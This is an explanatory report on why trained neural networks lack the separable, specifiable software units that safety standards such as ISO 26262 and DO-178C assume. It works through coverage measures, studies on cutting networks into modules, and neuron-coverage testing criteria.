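# The lack of a meaningful software unit in neural networks

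## What a software unit is and what test coverage says about it

Neural networks lack a meaningful software unit, which makes it harder to test them and to argue that they are safe. Engineers build an ordinary program from units, such as functions. A unit is the smallest part that has its own specification and that a tester can run alone. Because each unit has a stated job, people who have never read the code can learn something from a test report about it. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers that an automatic procedure has tuned on examples. It has parts too, sometimes billions of them, but nobody wrote a specification for any one of them, and researchers have not yet shown that any of them does the job of a function.

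A tester who has run 95% of a program's branches can list the other 5% and explain what each is for. If the tests instead activate 95% of a neural network's neurons, the tester can list the rest by number but can't explain what each is for.

### Units in safety standards

The most careful definitions come from industries where faulty software can kill people. Carmakers follow ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronics and software in road vehicles. Its vocabulary volume, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), defines a component as something "logically or technically separable" that consists of hardware parts or software units. *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches* (2021) quotes the standard's definition of a software unit, the lowest level of this hierarchy, as an "atomic level software component" that can undergo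 "stand-alone testing".

A unit also has a design. According to *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), the design under ISO 26262 covers the unit's inputs, outputs, error handling and behaviour in enough detail for someone to code it. The requirement behind the design can be as short as one sentence. *Knowledge and skills requirements for the software design and testing* (2019) gives an automotive example in which the unit must send a value named U_DC (presumably a voltage) over the CAN bus, as prescribed in a separate document. The CAN bus is the shared wiring on which a car's controllers exchange messages.

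Aircraft software follows different guidance, DO-178C, which divides requirements into levels. High-level requirements describe what the software should do at its boundaries with the rest of the system, as George Romanski, head of the verification company Verocel, explains in Electronic Design's *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment*. Engineers then decide on an architecture and refine these into low-level requirements, which DO-178C defines as those "from which Source Code can be directly implemented without further information" (quoted in Aravantinos and Diehl, 2018, *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks*). The same paper adds that engineers can break up a requirement only once they have broken up the function, because each smaller requirement must be assigned to a smaller part.

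*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) describes how engineers start from a hazard, set a safety goal against it, and refine that goal into functional, then technical, then software requirements. Development then follows the "V model", in which design phases run down the left side, from requirements through architecture to units, and each has a matching test phase on the right. At every step engineers record traces, which are links between one document and the next. A trace can be as simple as a comment above a function giving the number of its requirement. Aravantinos and Diehl point out that code engineers cannot trace may be unnecessary or may add behaviour nobody wanted, and that a requirement without code is often one that somebody forgot.

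### A speed limiter, from requirement to test

Suppose a company wants to hold its delivery vans to 90 km/h. (The example is invented, and a real limiter would be gentler.) The system requirement is that the van shall not exceed 90 km/h. One high-level software requirement drawn from it is that the software shall withhold engine power above that speed. The low-level requirement for one function, number LLR-7, then reads: given the speed in km/h and the pedal position in percent, return 0 if the speed is above 90, and otherwise return the pedal position. A programmer needs nothing more in order to write this:

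```
# LLR-7
def limit_throttle(speed, pedal):
    throttle = pedal
    if speed > 90:
        throttle = 0
    return throttle
```

Two unit tests follow from the requirement. With the pedal at 40, the function must return 40 at 60 km/h and 0 at 100 km/h. A tester can run both on a laptop, without the van.

Structural coverage is the share of a program's internal parts that a set of tests exercises, and some measures of it are stricter than others. Statement coverage is the share of statements that the tests execute. Branch coverage is the share of branches they execute, where a branch is one of the ways execution can continue from a decision. ISO notes that an if-statement always has two branches, one for true and one for false, even if the programmer wrote no "else". This applies to the limiter. The results below count the four lines inside the function as its statements.

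| Tests run | Statements | Branches | Behaviour nobody has tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h only | 3 of 4 | 1 of 2 | Cutting the throttle above 90 km/h |
| 100 km/h only | 4 of 4 | 1 of 2 | Passing the pedal through at 90 km/h or below |
| Both | 4 of 4 | 2 of 2 | None that the branches distinguish |

The last column is the useful one because a fleet manager would see why "nobody has checked that the limiter works" matters, but would learn little from "one branch of two". The tester can work out which behavior is unchecked from the untested branch because the branch belongs to a function whose purpose is written down.

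The middle row shows why engineers regard statement coverage as weak. If the programmer had mistakenly typed `throttle = 0` in the first line, the test at 100 km/h would still execute every statement and pass, even though the van would never start moving. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001), a NASA guide to testing avionics software, describes a similar case in which a single input runs every statement in a short fragment with two decisions but does not reveal that someone wrote "or" instead of "and".

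Branch coverage can also leave part of a decision untested when the decision combines several true-or-false parts, called conditions. If the van has an emergency button that lifts the limit, the decision becomes `speed > 90 and not emergency`. The two existing tests, both with the button off, still take both branches and score 100%, but neither tests the button. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) closes this gap by requiring tests in which each condition, by itself, changes the outcome of the decision. For the limiter, it is enough to add a third test at 100 km/h with the button on. This test differs from the earlier one at 100 km/h only in the button, and the outcome must change.

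In general, isolating the effect of each condition in a decision with n conditions takes at least n + 1 tests. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with three conditions, "(a > 3 or b = 0) and c ≠ 4". Two tests are enough to make each condition, and the whole decision, true once and false once. Isolating the effect of each condition takes two more.

Testing every combination would be more thorough, but it takes 2ⁿ tests for n conditions. Hayhurst and colleagues reproduce a count of the logical expressions in software from five airborne systems. Of roughly 20,000 expressions, more than 16,000 had a single condition, but two had 36 or more. At a hundred tests a second, testing all the combinations of 36 conditions would take about 22 years, while MC/DC could require only 37 tests.

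The tutorial covers DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C. *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) describes DO-178C as an update of DO-178B rather than a rewrite. DO-178B requires more coverage when a software failure could do more harm. Software at the three most critical levels needs statement coverage, the top two levels also need decision coverage (the same as branch coverage for a simple if-statement), and only the most critical level, A, needs MC/DC.

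### What full coverage leaves open

Coverage measures which code the tests ran, not whether the results were right. Suppose the programmer typed 95 instead of 90. Both original tests still pass, and statement and branch coverage are still 100%, but the van will pull away at 93 km/h. The percentages would also be the same if the tester ran the function but forgot to check what it returned. The avionics guidance that Hayhurst and colleagues quote is meant to prevent this by defining code as "exercised" only if someone has compared its behaviour with its requirement. That comparison is extra work, which no coverage tool does by counting lines.

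Structural coverage cannot reveal missing code either. If the company also wanted a warning light whenever the limiter acts, and everyone forgot to program it, the tests could still execute every line. Avionics developers therefore first confirm that every requirement has tests, then look for code that those tests never reached. Such code may point to a missing test, a missing requirement or a function that serves no purpose. Any new test should come from a requirement rather than from the unexecuted code. The 2011 edition of ISO 26262 has a comparable rule, which Salay and Czarnecki reproduce. If structural coverage looks insufficient, the team must either specify more tests or give a reason for not doing so.

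Coverage is therefore a way of finding gaps in a test suite, and its advocates do not claim that it does more. Hayhurst and colleagues concede that nobody had found an objective test measure of software quality, and they give this as one reason the industry relies on coverage.

### Who needs the description

People who rely on a system without reading its internals want different things from a description of it. A safety assessor, for example, has to trace a hazard to the part that prevents it and to the evidence that the part works. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) say that one reason to divide software into components is that human assessors can understand the pieces more easily than the whole.

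An operator, such as a driver, cares much more about when to take over than about the system's parts. Misjudging when to take over is dangerous even if nothing malfunctions. Salay and colleagues describe drivers who overestimate how smart an assistance system is and stop watching the steering.

A domain expert can judge whether the system reaches its answers for sensible reasons. Almost anyone qualifies as an expert on pedestrians (Salay and Czarnecki remark that all humans are experts on recognising them), but judging a network that reads X-rays takes a radiologist. A customer mostly wants to know whether the product will work on their own roads and in their own weather. From here on, "user" covers all four. A description that helps an assessor may be useless to a driver, so it makes sense to ask which user could act on a given description.

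### The parts of a neural network

A neuron is the basic computing element of a network. It takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple function. The number that comes out is the neuron's activation. In the notation of Sun and colleagues, slightly simplified:

u = b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

activation = u if u ≥ 0, otherwise 0

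The second line is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which Sun and colleagues in 2018 called by far the most popular choice for this step. The "unit" in its name does not refer to a software unit. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes its inputs from the one before.

A toy network from the same paper shows the arithmetic. It has two inputs, here set to 0 and 1, and all its biases are zero. The first neuron of the next layer has weights 4 and 1, so its sum is 4·0 + 1·1 = 1, and its activation is 1. The second has weights 0 and −2, so its sum is −2, which ReLU turns into 0. The third has weights −1 and 1, and its activation is 1. In the layer after that, a neuron with weights 2, −7 and 1 computes 2·1 − 7·0 + 1·1 = 3. The weight of −7 made no difference because it was multiplied by the second neuron's activation of 0, but it could dominate for another input.

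Networks that process images are often convolutional. In a convolutional layer, a small grid of weights slides across the image and performs the same calculation at every position, producing a grid of activations called a feature map. Each set of weights and its feature map make up one channel, and a layer commonly has dozens or hundreds of channels. In a network that sorts images into categories, the last layer produces one number per category, called the class score, and the category with the highest score is the network's answer.

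Engineers supply examples with correct answers, a layout of layers, and a loss function, a formula for how wrong an output is. Training, rather than an engineer, then sets the weights, adjusting them in many small steps to reduce the loss. Aravantinos and Diehl observe that the result is better thought of as memory than as code, since training changes the stored values but not the program text.

Code coverage is a poor measure of how thoroughly a neural network has been tested, because the code of a typical network is a short series of multiplications and additions that every input passes through. A single photograph can execute practically all of it. Sun and colleagues point out that a network's control flow does not represent what the network has learned, which is why testers have proposed counting neurons instead. Salay and colleagues argue that a network trained to do a whole task, such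 as turning raw sensor data into steering commands, has no unit level at all.

### Four conditions for a unit

Judging such claims requires a standard that does not assume the answer. This report uses four conditions of its own: a unit must be separable, describable, composable and stable. Each comes from the practices above, but no safety standard lists them in this form.

A part is separable if someone can run it or examine it alone, as in the stand-alone testing of ISO 26262. The limiter is separable because it takes two numbers and returns one, and nothing else in the van affects the result. Having a clear location doesn't make a part separable. For example, the effect of a line from the middle of the function depends on a variable that other lines set.

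A part is describable if someone can state what it does in terms that users understand, and if an observation could show the statement to be false. "Returns 0 above 90 km/h" qualifies because a nonzero output at 93 km/h would disprove it. "Helps with speed" doesn't qualify because it is too vague to disprove. Salay and Czarnecki explain that a specification covers a potentially infinite set of cases, while a training set covers only the cases in it.

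Salay and Czarnecki also judged which of the verification and testing methods that ISO 26262 recommends would still apply under various handicaps, and weighted the methods by how strongly the standard recommends them. Without a specification, but with a readable implementation, about half of each group still applies. With a specification but an unreadable implementation, only 26% of the verification methods still apply, but 97% of the testing methods do. These scores depend on the researchers' own judgement of each method, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Even so, the 97% is the best argument against caring about units, because it suggests that a tester with a good specification of the whole system can do most of the recommended testing without looking inside. But that specification is hard to get. Salay and Czarnecki ask, for example, what the specification for recognising a pedestrian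 would be.

Parts are composable if the behaviour of the whole follows from statements about the parts, apart from a remainder that someone has measured. On a long descent, for example, the van can roll past 90 km/h with the throttle at zero. The van then violates its requirement even though the limiter function meets its own, but the engineers know exactly what is missing, because no unit yet controls the brakes. Ordinary code does not compose automatically, either. Functions that share variables can interfere with one another, and the software volume of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) tells developers to choose languages that support modularity and encapsulation. Programmers have to work for composability, so it would be unfair to expect it of a network without similar work, or to demand that it leave no remainder.

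The last condition is stability. A part is stable if it turns up again after retraining, or when a researcher looks for it with another method. Stability is rarely an issue in ordinary code, because a function is still there after the next build. But Salay and colleagues note that retraining a network may give a different result even with the same training set, and that two results can behave alike while differing greatly in structure. This makes it hard to reuse parts of an earlier safety assessment.

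"The same part" here means any part that fits the same description, wherever it is. Programmers already accept this for code. Hayhurst and colleagues point out that a requirement to double a number y can be implemented as 2 * y, y + y or y / 0.5. A function may likewise move from one set of neurons to another without the network failing the condition. The network fails if no part fits the old description after retraining, because what an assessor wrote about that part no longer applies.

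## Whether a trained network divides into units

A trained network plainly has parts. What is in dispute is whether any part smaller than the whole has a job that someone could specify and test. The argument that none does has four steps:

1. A unit needs its own specification, and engineers normally get one by breaking a larger requirement into smaller ones.
2. Engineers use neural networks for tasks where nobody has managed to do this.
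3. Training adjusts all the weights together to reduce errors in the final output. It gives no part a job of its own, so any division of labour inside the network is a by-product.
4. The next training run may produce a different by-product, which would make a description of the old one useless.

Aravantinos and Diehl argue from requirements that a trained network does not divide into meaningful units, and Salay and colleagues argue the same from training. If both are right, the smallest thing a tester can test is the whole network.

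### Requirements that nobody can break down

Aravantinos and Diehl consider requirements such as recognising obstacles in an urban setting. If engineers could refine this into an architecture and low-level requirements, like those for the speed limiter, they could program each piece by hand without a network. Engineers in computer vision tried to do this for decades, and neural networks outperformed the results. Aravantinos and Diehl conclude that engineers generally cannot refine the requirements they give to networks into low-level ones, and they attribute this to the tasks rather than the networks.

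Aravantinos and Diehl suggest that a network's nearest equivalent to low-level requirements is everything the training software needs: the training data, the layout of the layers, and settings such as the loss function and the random seeds. But none of these specifies what a part of the network should do, so testers have no basis for writing low-level tests. They can still test the whole network, but they can't expect it to pass every test. An obstacle detector that fails one test in a hundred may be working as well as anyone hoped, even though the same failure rate in a speed limiter would mean it had a bug.

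The argument is most convincing for perception. For other tasks, a team might choose a network simply because it is cheaper to build, even though engineers could have broken the task down. The argument also concerns only what engineers know before training. Aravantinos and Diehl themselves credit networks with finding "more relevant decompositions" than human engineers had. If so, a trained network could contain a decomposition that nobody wrote down, and researchers could look for it after training.

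Aravantinos and Diehl proposed two substitutes rather than wait for that search to succeed. One is a finer description of the inputs, which they call a domain coverage model. The other is a record of the engineers' decisions that links each version of the network to the previous one and its score, to show that every change was an improvement. They concede that a developer could cheat by hiding the intermediate versions. An anonymous reviewer, whose comments they print, objected that the finer description gives no confidence that the trained network will meet its requirement. The record of decisions has a similar weakness, because it can show an assessor that the score has improved but not what any part of the network does.

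### Structure that may not survive retraining

Salay and colleagues consider a network that other researchers trained to steer a car directly from raw sensor data. A conventional self-driving system has separate components for jobs such as detecting lanes and planning a path. The steering network has only layers, which Salay and colleagues regard as a generic mechanism for running whatever training produces. They therefore see no unit level in it, where a unit has its usual meaning of a component that engineers can develop independently of the architecture.

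They hold this view even if someone can extract parts with distinct functions from the trained network. Such structure emerges during training without being designed, and retraining on slightly different data can change it "arbitrarily". They therefore recommend that ISO 26262 not encourage end-to-end networks, which do a whole task from raw input to final output.

Much of the argument depends on the word "arbitrarily", which Salay and colleagues support by reasoning about how training works rather than with an experiment. For the argument to hold, it must be true that retraining could leave the network with no part that detects lanes. Moving lane detection to other neurons would not be enough, because the stability condition allows that. Only experiments can settle whether retraining can have the stronger effect.

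### How much of the safety standard still applies

Salay and colleagues also checked how well the software techniques in ISO 26262 suit machine learning. The standard lists 75 techniques, of which 34 apply to units. About 40% of those 34 do not apply to a trained network, and the rest apply either directly or after some adaptation.

Choosing test inputs at the limits of a range still works because it doesn't depend on what is inside the unit. Fault injection, in which testers deliberately damage the unit to see what happens, also works. For example, they can break a network's connections or change its weights at random. A walk-through, in which reviewers go through the code together, needs adapting because nobody can read a network the way they read code. A rule against using the same variable name more than once has no equivalent in a network.

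ISO 26262 highly recommends 27 of the 34 techniques at ASIL D, its highest risk level, according to *Automotive safety and machine learning* (Henriksson, Borg and Englund, 2018). By Salay and colleagues' assessment, seven of the 27 need adapting, including branch coverage and MC/DC. Henriksson and colleagues asked two automotive experts how to adapt the seven, and the answer for both coverage measures was that current tools already handle them. This is true but helps little, because a single input exercises nearly all of a network's code. Henriksson and colleagues call full branch coverage irrelevant for a network, and would rather have testers check how sharply its output reacts to small changes in the input.

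These counts are weak evidence that networks lack units. Many of the techniques fail simply because they assume a programming language such as C. Salay and colleagues point out that this bias also makes it hard to accept software written in other mature programming styles. More importantly, they assumed that engineers would use machine learning only inside units and connect the units with ordinary code, so they treated each network as a unit from the outset.

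### The whole network as one unit

The same assumption gives a simple reply to the argument. A carmaker could declare the whole network to be one unit, write a specification for it and test it like any other. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018) reports on six workshops with companies from the Swedish automotive industry, including Volvo. Two questions that the workshops left open were whether ISO 26262 should class a network as a software unit or as a component, and what the standard's requirement for complete test coverage would mean for a network.

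The workshops used a camera-based animal detector as their example. It can miss an animal, which risks hitting it, or report one that isn't there, which risks an emergency stop and a rear-end collision.

The detector is separable, since a tester can feed it photographs on a laptop. It is also stable in the sense used here, because a retrained detector still fits the description "detects animals". Testers would have to measure its error rates again, though, since it may fail on different photographs.

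The detector can also be composable. If another component brakes whenever the detector reports an animal, engineers can use the detector's error rate and the brakes' specification to estimate how often the car will fail to brake. Workshop participants also discussed a "safety cage", a supervisor that monitors the input and hands control to conventional software when the input looks unlike the training data. In both cases the network is one part among several. The network that steers from raw sensor data does most of the job itself, so there are few other parts to combine it with.

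Describing the detector is harder. One photograph of a moose that it misses would disprove the statement "detects animals". But everyone expects some misses, so a useful specification has to state how many are acceptable and in what conditions. Borg and colleagues write that defining verifiable low-level requirements appears to be one of the greatest challenges. Partial specifications are easier to write. Salay and colleagues suggest that engineers can filter out some false detections with the rule that a pedestrian must be less than nine feet tall. Such a rule is still far from a full specification for recognising pedestrians.

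A whole network can therefore count as a unit, at least if someone can specify it, but it is a very large one. ISO 26262 guards against software made of a single huge component by restricting the size of components and requiring their contents to belong together. Without such rules, a company could call its entire braking software one unit and truthfully report that it had tested every unit, but an assessor could not tell from this what remained untested.

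The original argument still supports a narrower claim, that nobody has shown a unit smaller than the network. Testers who accept this can still use most of the recommended testing methods if they have the kind of whole-system specification that Salay and Czarnecki assumed. The standard changed slowly. In *Bridging Gaps in ISO 26262 for Testing Machine Learning (ML) Systems*, Iyenghar (2025) was still proposing to add life-cycle phases for machine learning to it.

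### What developers' unit tests exercise

Developers of deep learning software do write unit tests. *Beyond Accuracy* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) examined 9,129 open-source projects, starting from an IEEE definition of a unit much like ISO's. The units it identified were pieces of code, such as layers, loss functions and utilities for loading data.

Wang and colleagues found that 68% of the projects had no unit tests. The true share with tests may be lower than 32%, because they counted any project with "test" in the name or path of a Python file, which would include a script that only measures a model's accuracy on test data. In the projects with tests, more than 70% of the tests covered layers and utilities, and about half of the test files checked inputs and outputs, such as the shape of an array.

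One test that Wang and colleagues reproduce runs a convolutional layer and checks that the output has the shape 2 × 5 × 5 × 4, meaning two images, each with four feature maps of 5 by 5 activations. The layer would pass with any weights, trained or untrained, even if they were all zero. The test is useful because a wrong shape could break the rest of the program, but it tests only the code that does the multiplying and adding.

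Tests of this kind can catch serious bugs. Wang and colleagues describe a user whose model for predicting match results always showed 100% accuracy and a loss of zero. The loss function the user chose first rescales a model's outputs so that they add up to 1. The model had only one output, so the rescaled output was always 1 and the loss was always 0. A test that the loss is not zero would have revealed the mistake.

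The real software units in deep learning projects are in the code that builds and trains the network. Only 5% of the test files checked variables such as weights, and those tests checked things like whether the values had the right shape or whether training could update them, not what the network had learned.

### Cutting a trained network into modules

Researchers have also tried to get smaller units out of the trained network itself. Most of this work deals with classifiers, which sort inputs into a fixed list of classes, and aims at one module per class. Rangeet Pan and Hridesh Rajan published an early version in 2020 that split networks into modules by "concern", a software engineer's term for one matter a program has to deal with. They later extended the method to convolutional networks.

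In *DNN Modularization via Activation-Driven Training*, Ngo, Hassan and colleagues (2024) describe a simple way to cut a network into modules. They run the training images of one class, such as cats, through the network and record how often each neuron is active (has a nonzero activation). Neurons that are active for at least 90% of the cat images go into the cat module, along with their weights. They repeat this for every class. Each module outputs only the score for its class, and the class with the highest score is the answer, as in the original network.

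An invented example with three neurons shows how modules come to share parts:

| Neuron | Active on cat images | Active on dog images | Goes into |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 97% | Both modules |
| B | 95% | 10% | Cat module |
| C | 20% | 93% | Dog module |

In real networks the shared portion can be far larger. Ngo and colleagues tried two earlier methods, GradSplitter and INCITE, on the convolutional network VGG16. They had trained it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. GradSplitter's modules contained on average 58.7% of the network's weights, and two modules shared 55.3%. About 94% of a typical module was therefore also in any other module. For INCITE the figure was about 98%, and with so much overlap it is hard to call the module for cats separate from the module for dogs.

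### Training a network to be modular

Ordinary training gives the classes no reason to use separate neurons. Ngo and colleagues supply one with a method called MODA, which adds three terms to the loss function:

total loss = classification loss + α · affinity loss + β · dispersion loss + γ · compactness loss

The affinity loss is high when two images of the same class produce different patterns of activation in a layer, and the dispersion loss is high when images of different classes produce similar patterns. The compactness loss grows with the size of the activations, so reducing it pushes unnecessary ones towards zero. MODA compares two patterns by treating them as lists of numbers and taking the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 if the lists are proportional and 0 if no neuron is active in both. The constants α, β and γ set the weight of each term, and Ngo and colleagues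 used 1, 1 and 0.3.

On CIFAR-10, the average module kept 2.7% of VGG16's weights. Models that Ngo and colleagues assembled from these modules classified 94.5% of images correctly, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the modules averaged 5.9% of the network, and accuracy was 78.2% either way. Ngo and colleagues also put modules from strong networks into weaker ones, which raised accuracy on the replaced class by an average of 12 percentage points and on the other classes slightly. They had to train a small extra layer to make the scores from the two networks comparable.

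MODA shows that deliberate work on composability can help in a network, as it does in ordinary code. But two CIFAR-10 modules still typically share 1.4% of the network's weights, about half of a module that contains 2.7% of them. Nearly all the weights in the first three convolutional layers are shared, while the overlap in the last three is below 0.15%. Early layers typically respond to simple features such as edges, which cats and dogs both have. A fault in those layers could affect every module, so an assessor could not treat the modules as independent.

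MODA's success is also weak evidence about ordinary networks, because Ngo and colleagues trained theirs to be modular. A carmaker that wanted such modules would have to train its networks that way too.

### A stricter test of decomposition

Researchers have mostly judged modules by their accuracy on test data. *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (Lee, Seong and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is too lenient. Two classifiers can be equally accurate and still disagree on inputs near the decision boundary, where an arbitrarily small change can switch the predicted class. The paper therefore requires a decomposition to maintain agreement near this boundary, limit overlap between modules, and achieve a real reduction in size.

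To check agreement, Lee and colleagues recombine the modules and compare the answers with those of the original network. The two may differ on at most 10% of inputs near the boundary. Measuring the distance to the boundary is impractical, so they use the margin, the gap between the highest and second-highest class scores. If a network gives an article a score of 4.1 for "company", 3.9 for "school" and 0.2 for "plant", the margin is 4.1 − 3.9 = 0.2, and a small change might switch the answer to "school". They count the 20% of inputs with the smallest margins as near the boundary.

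For overlap, let Sᵢ and Sⱼ be the sets of neurons that two modules use. Then:

overlap = |Sᵢ ∩ Sⱼ| / |Sᵢ ∪ Sⱼ|

The overlap between two modules is the number of neurons in both divided by the number in at least one of them, and it may not exceed 0.5 for any pair. The cat and dog modules in the three-neuron example share one neuron out of three, so their overlap is 0.33. Every module must also leave out at least 30% of the network. Without these limits, anyone could pass by making one complete copy of the network for each class.

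To search for suitable modules, Lee and colleagues make one copy of the network per class and learn a mask for each copy that lists the neurons or channels to keep. They leave the weights unchanged and aim to remove half of the neurons or channels. They also create extra inputs very close to the boundary by altering an input until the answer changes, then repeatedly taking the midpoint between two inputs that receive different answers.

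The experiment used BERT-small, a small language model, trained for two tasks, sorting text into the 14 categories of DBPedia-14 and sorting news into the four categories of AG News. The table also includes two attempts with Wanda, an existing method for shrinking networks.

| Task and method | Disagreement near the boundary (limit 0.10) | Largest overlap (limit 0.50) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
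| DBPedia-14, learned masks | 0.052 | 0.36 | Passes |
| AG News, learned masks | 0.21 | 0.40 | Fails on agreement |
| DBPedia-14, learned masks that start by favouring large weights | 0.13 | 0.92 | Fails on both |
| DBPedia-14, Wanda removing single weights | 0.010 | 0.99 | Fails on overlap |
| DBPedia-14, Wanda removing whole neurons | 0.38 | 0.99 | Fails on both |

When Wanda removes individual weights, the modules reproduce the original network's answers almost perfectly, but only because all 14 are practically the same network. This would be the best decomposition in the table if accuracy were the only test.

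Lee and colleagues also tested two vision models on CIFAR-10, the convolutional ResNet-34 and DeiT-small, which uses the transformer design common in language models. The learned masks kept the modules distinct, but both models failed because the recombined modules disagreed with the original too often near the boundary. Removing individual weights instead could restore agreement, but only when the modules were nearly identical.

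Lee and colleagues conclude that language transformers can be decomposable and that vision models resist decomposition. For language, their experiments establish only that one small model can be decomposed for one of the two tasks tested. On the other task, the same kind of model had twice the permitted disagreement. They suggest that having fewer classes may make each module's job harder, but acknowledge that the two tasks also differ in other ways. Their conclusion about vision models is based on a single set of photographs.

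Even that success depended on the search method. With the same model and task, masks that started by favouring large weights ended up with an overlap of 0.92 instead of 0.36. This counts against stability, because a different search did not find the same parts. It also makes the failures less conclusive, because Lee and colleagues define decomposability as a property of the model, and a model could have that property even if one search failed to find it.

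The modules that passed also varied in how closely they matched the original. The worst of the 14, run on its own, disagreed with the original on 51% of inputs near the boundary, compared with about 7% for the median module. The recombined classifier still does well because the other modules can compensate for one module's errors. Unit testing is useful because engineers can judge the whole from its parts, but a tester who ran the worst module alone would reject it and wrongly conclude that the whole fails.

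### Whether a user could act on a class module

Even if researchers overcame these problems and gave an assessor a clean set of modules, the description of the cat module would be that it gives cats a high score. Anyone could have written that before the network was cut up, because a classifier already has one output per class. Cutting up the network shows which weights are involved, but it does not divide the job of recognising cats into smaller jobs. The speed limiter's requirement consists of a speed and an action. An equally informative description of the cat module would have to include what makes something a cat, and no such specification exists.

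Class modules are stable in one respect. After retraining, a new cat module will still fit the description "gives cats a high score", but only because that description is thin enough to fit many different modules.

Modules mainly benefit engineers, who can replace one and know which weights they have changed. A customer who needs only three of a network's 100 classes might also welcome a smaller model. But an assessor who asks why a car missed a pedestrian at dusk would learn only that the pedestrian module gave too low a score. A radiologist could not tell just from having a "fracture" module whether it responds to the bone or to something else in the X-ray, and modules would not help a driver judge when to take over.

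The network that steers from raw sensor data could not be divided into class modules either, because it outputs a steering command instead of choosing from a list of classes.

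## What neuron coverage counts

Neurons are easier to find than modules because every network is already divided into them. A testing tool can record each neuron's activation on every test.

*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) proposed neuron coverage, the share of neurons that a set of tests activates, and justified it by comparing a neuron to a statement in a program. A statement transforms the results of earlier statements and passes on its own result, and a neuron does the same with the activations of earlier neurons. A network has no explicit branches, but a neuron's influence on later neurons shrinks as its output falls and disappears at zero. An inactive neuron is therefore a little like a statement that the program skipped.

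DeepXplore gives the example of a small network that tells cars from faces, in which each neuron has a label such as "Nose" or "Red". Random photographs rarely activate both of these neurons at once, so a tester might never discover that the network mistakes a clown for a car. With such labels, anyone could understand a report that no test had activated "Nose", but DeepXplore acknowledges in a footnote that one cannot always match a neuron to a particular object or property. The clown is also an odd example for neuron coverage, because the measure counts neurons one at a time, and pictures of an ordinary face and a red car would cover both neurons.

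Pei and colleagues offered two pieces of evidence for the analogy. First, ten random inputs ran 100% of the Python code for each of their 15 networks but never activated more than 34% of the neurons. Full neuron coverage is therefore harder to reach than full code coverage, but the same would be true of almost any finer count. Second, they compared pairs of handwritten digits in a network with 268 neurons, where a typical image activated about 84. Two images of the same digit shared about 74 active neurons, and two images of different digits shared about 46. Activity clearly depends on the digit, but these counts do not show what any one neuron responds to.

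The DeepXplore tool found thousands of errors. In one, a steering network turned towards a guardrail after the tool darkened the picture. But the tool recognised errors by comparing several networks trained for the same task, and that comparison works whether or not neurons mean anything.

### The general form

Many other criteria followed. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, surveyed 89 papers and sorted the criteria that look inside a standard network by what they count. About 35% count paths through the network, 33% neurons, 27% layers and 4% connections. Most of those that produce a percentage follow one pattern. The tester divides the network into a set U of coverage units, gives each unit a score between 0 and 1 for a set of tests T, and takes the average:

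coverage(T) = (1 / |U|) · Σ score(u, T), summed over all units u in U

Branch coverage fits this pattern too. Its units are branches, and a branch scores 1 if at least one test takes it. A coverage unit is whatever the tester counts, and need not be a software unit.

For basic neuron coverage, the units are the neurons:

score(n, T) = 1 if out(n, x) > t for at least one test x in T, otherwise 0

Here out(n, x) is the activation of neuron n on input x, and t is a threshold that the tester chooses. (The formula printed in *DeepXplore* has "for all" tests, but its text and results require only one.)

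Measured coverage can depend more on the threshold than on the tests. In *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022) ran a standard set of 10,000 test images through LeNet-1, a small network that reads handwritten digits. Coverage was 100% at a threshold of 0, 31% at 0.5 and 24% at 0.75. For ResNet20, a larger network, it fell from 99% at 0.5 to 14% at 0.75. The speed limiter's threshold of 90 km/h comes from a requirement, but no requirement explains why an activation of 0.75 should count and one of 0.74 should not.

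### An alarm that never sounds

Suppose two sensors measure the same pressure, and an alarm must sound if they disagree by more than 1.5. (This example is invented.) The readings x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 2. A network with two hidden neurons, h₁ and h₂, computes the disagreement y:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

y = h₁ + h₂

The alarm sounds if y exceeds 1.5. The neuron h₁ is active when the first reading is higher, and h₂ when the second is.

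A tester tries the readings (1, 0) and (0, 1). The first test gives h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0, the second gives the reverse, and y is 1 both times. Each neuron has been active, so neuron coverage is 100% at a threshold of 0 or 0.5, but neither test has set off the alarm. If someone had typed 2.5 as the alarm limit, which no pair of readings can reach, both tests would have given the same results.

If ordinary code makes the final comparison, with a line such as `if y > 1.5`, branch coverage shows that the two tests never take the branch that sounds the alarm.

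Neuron coverage could also expose it if the network had a third neuron, ReLU(y − 1.5), that is active only when the alarm should sound. The tester would see that this neuron had stayed at zero, but would know why that mattered only because the designer had chosen the neuron's purpose. A trained network might contain a neuron just like it, but the coverage report would not distinguish that neuron from the others.

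### Ranges of activation

Basic neuron coverage treats an activation of 0.6 and one of 60 alike. Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, proposed finer criteria. They run the training data through the network and record the lowest and highest output of each neuron, lowₙ and highₙ. They then divide the range between these into k equal sections. The coverage units are the sections, and k-multisection neuron coverage is the share that the tests reach:

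KMNC(T, k) = Σₙ (number of n's sections that T reaches) / (k · |N|)

where N is the set of neurons. Two further criteria count outputs beyond the range seen in training. Let Upper be the set of neurons that some test pushes above highₙ, and Lower the set that some test pushes below lowₙ. Then:

neuron boundary coverage = (|Upper| + |Lower|) / (2 · |N|)

strong neuron activation coverage = |Upper| / |N|

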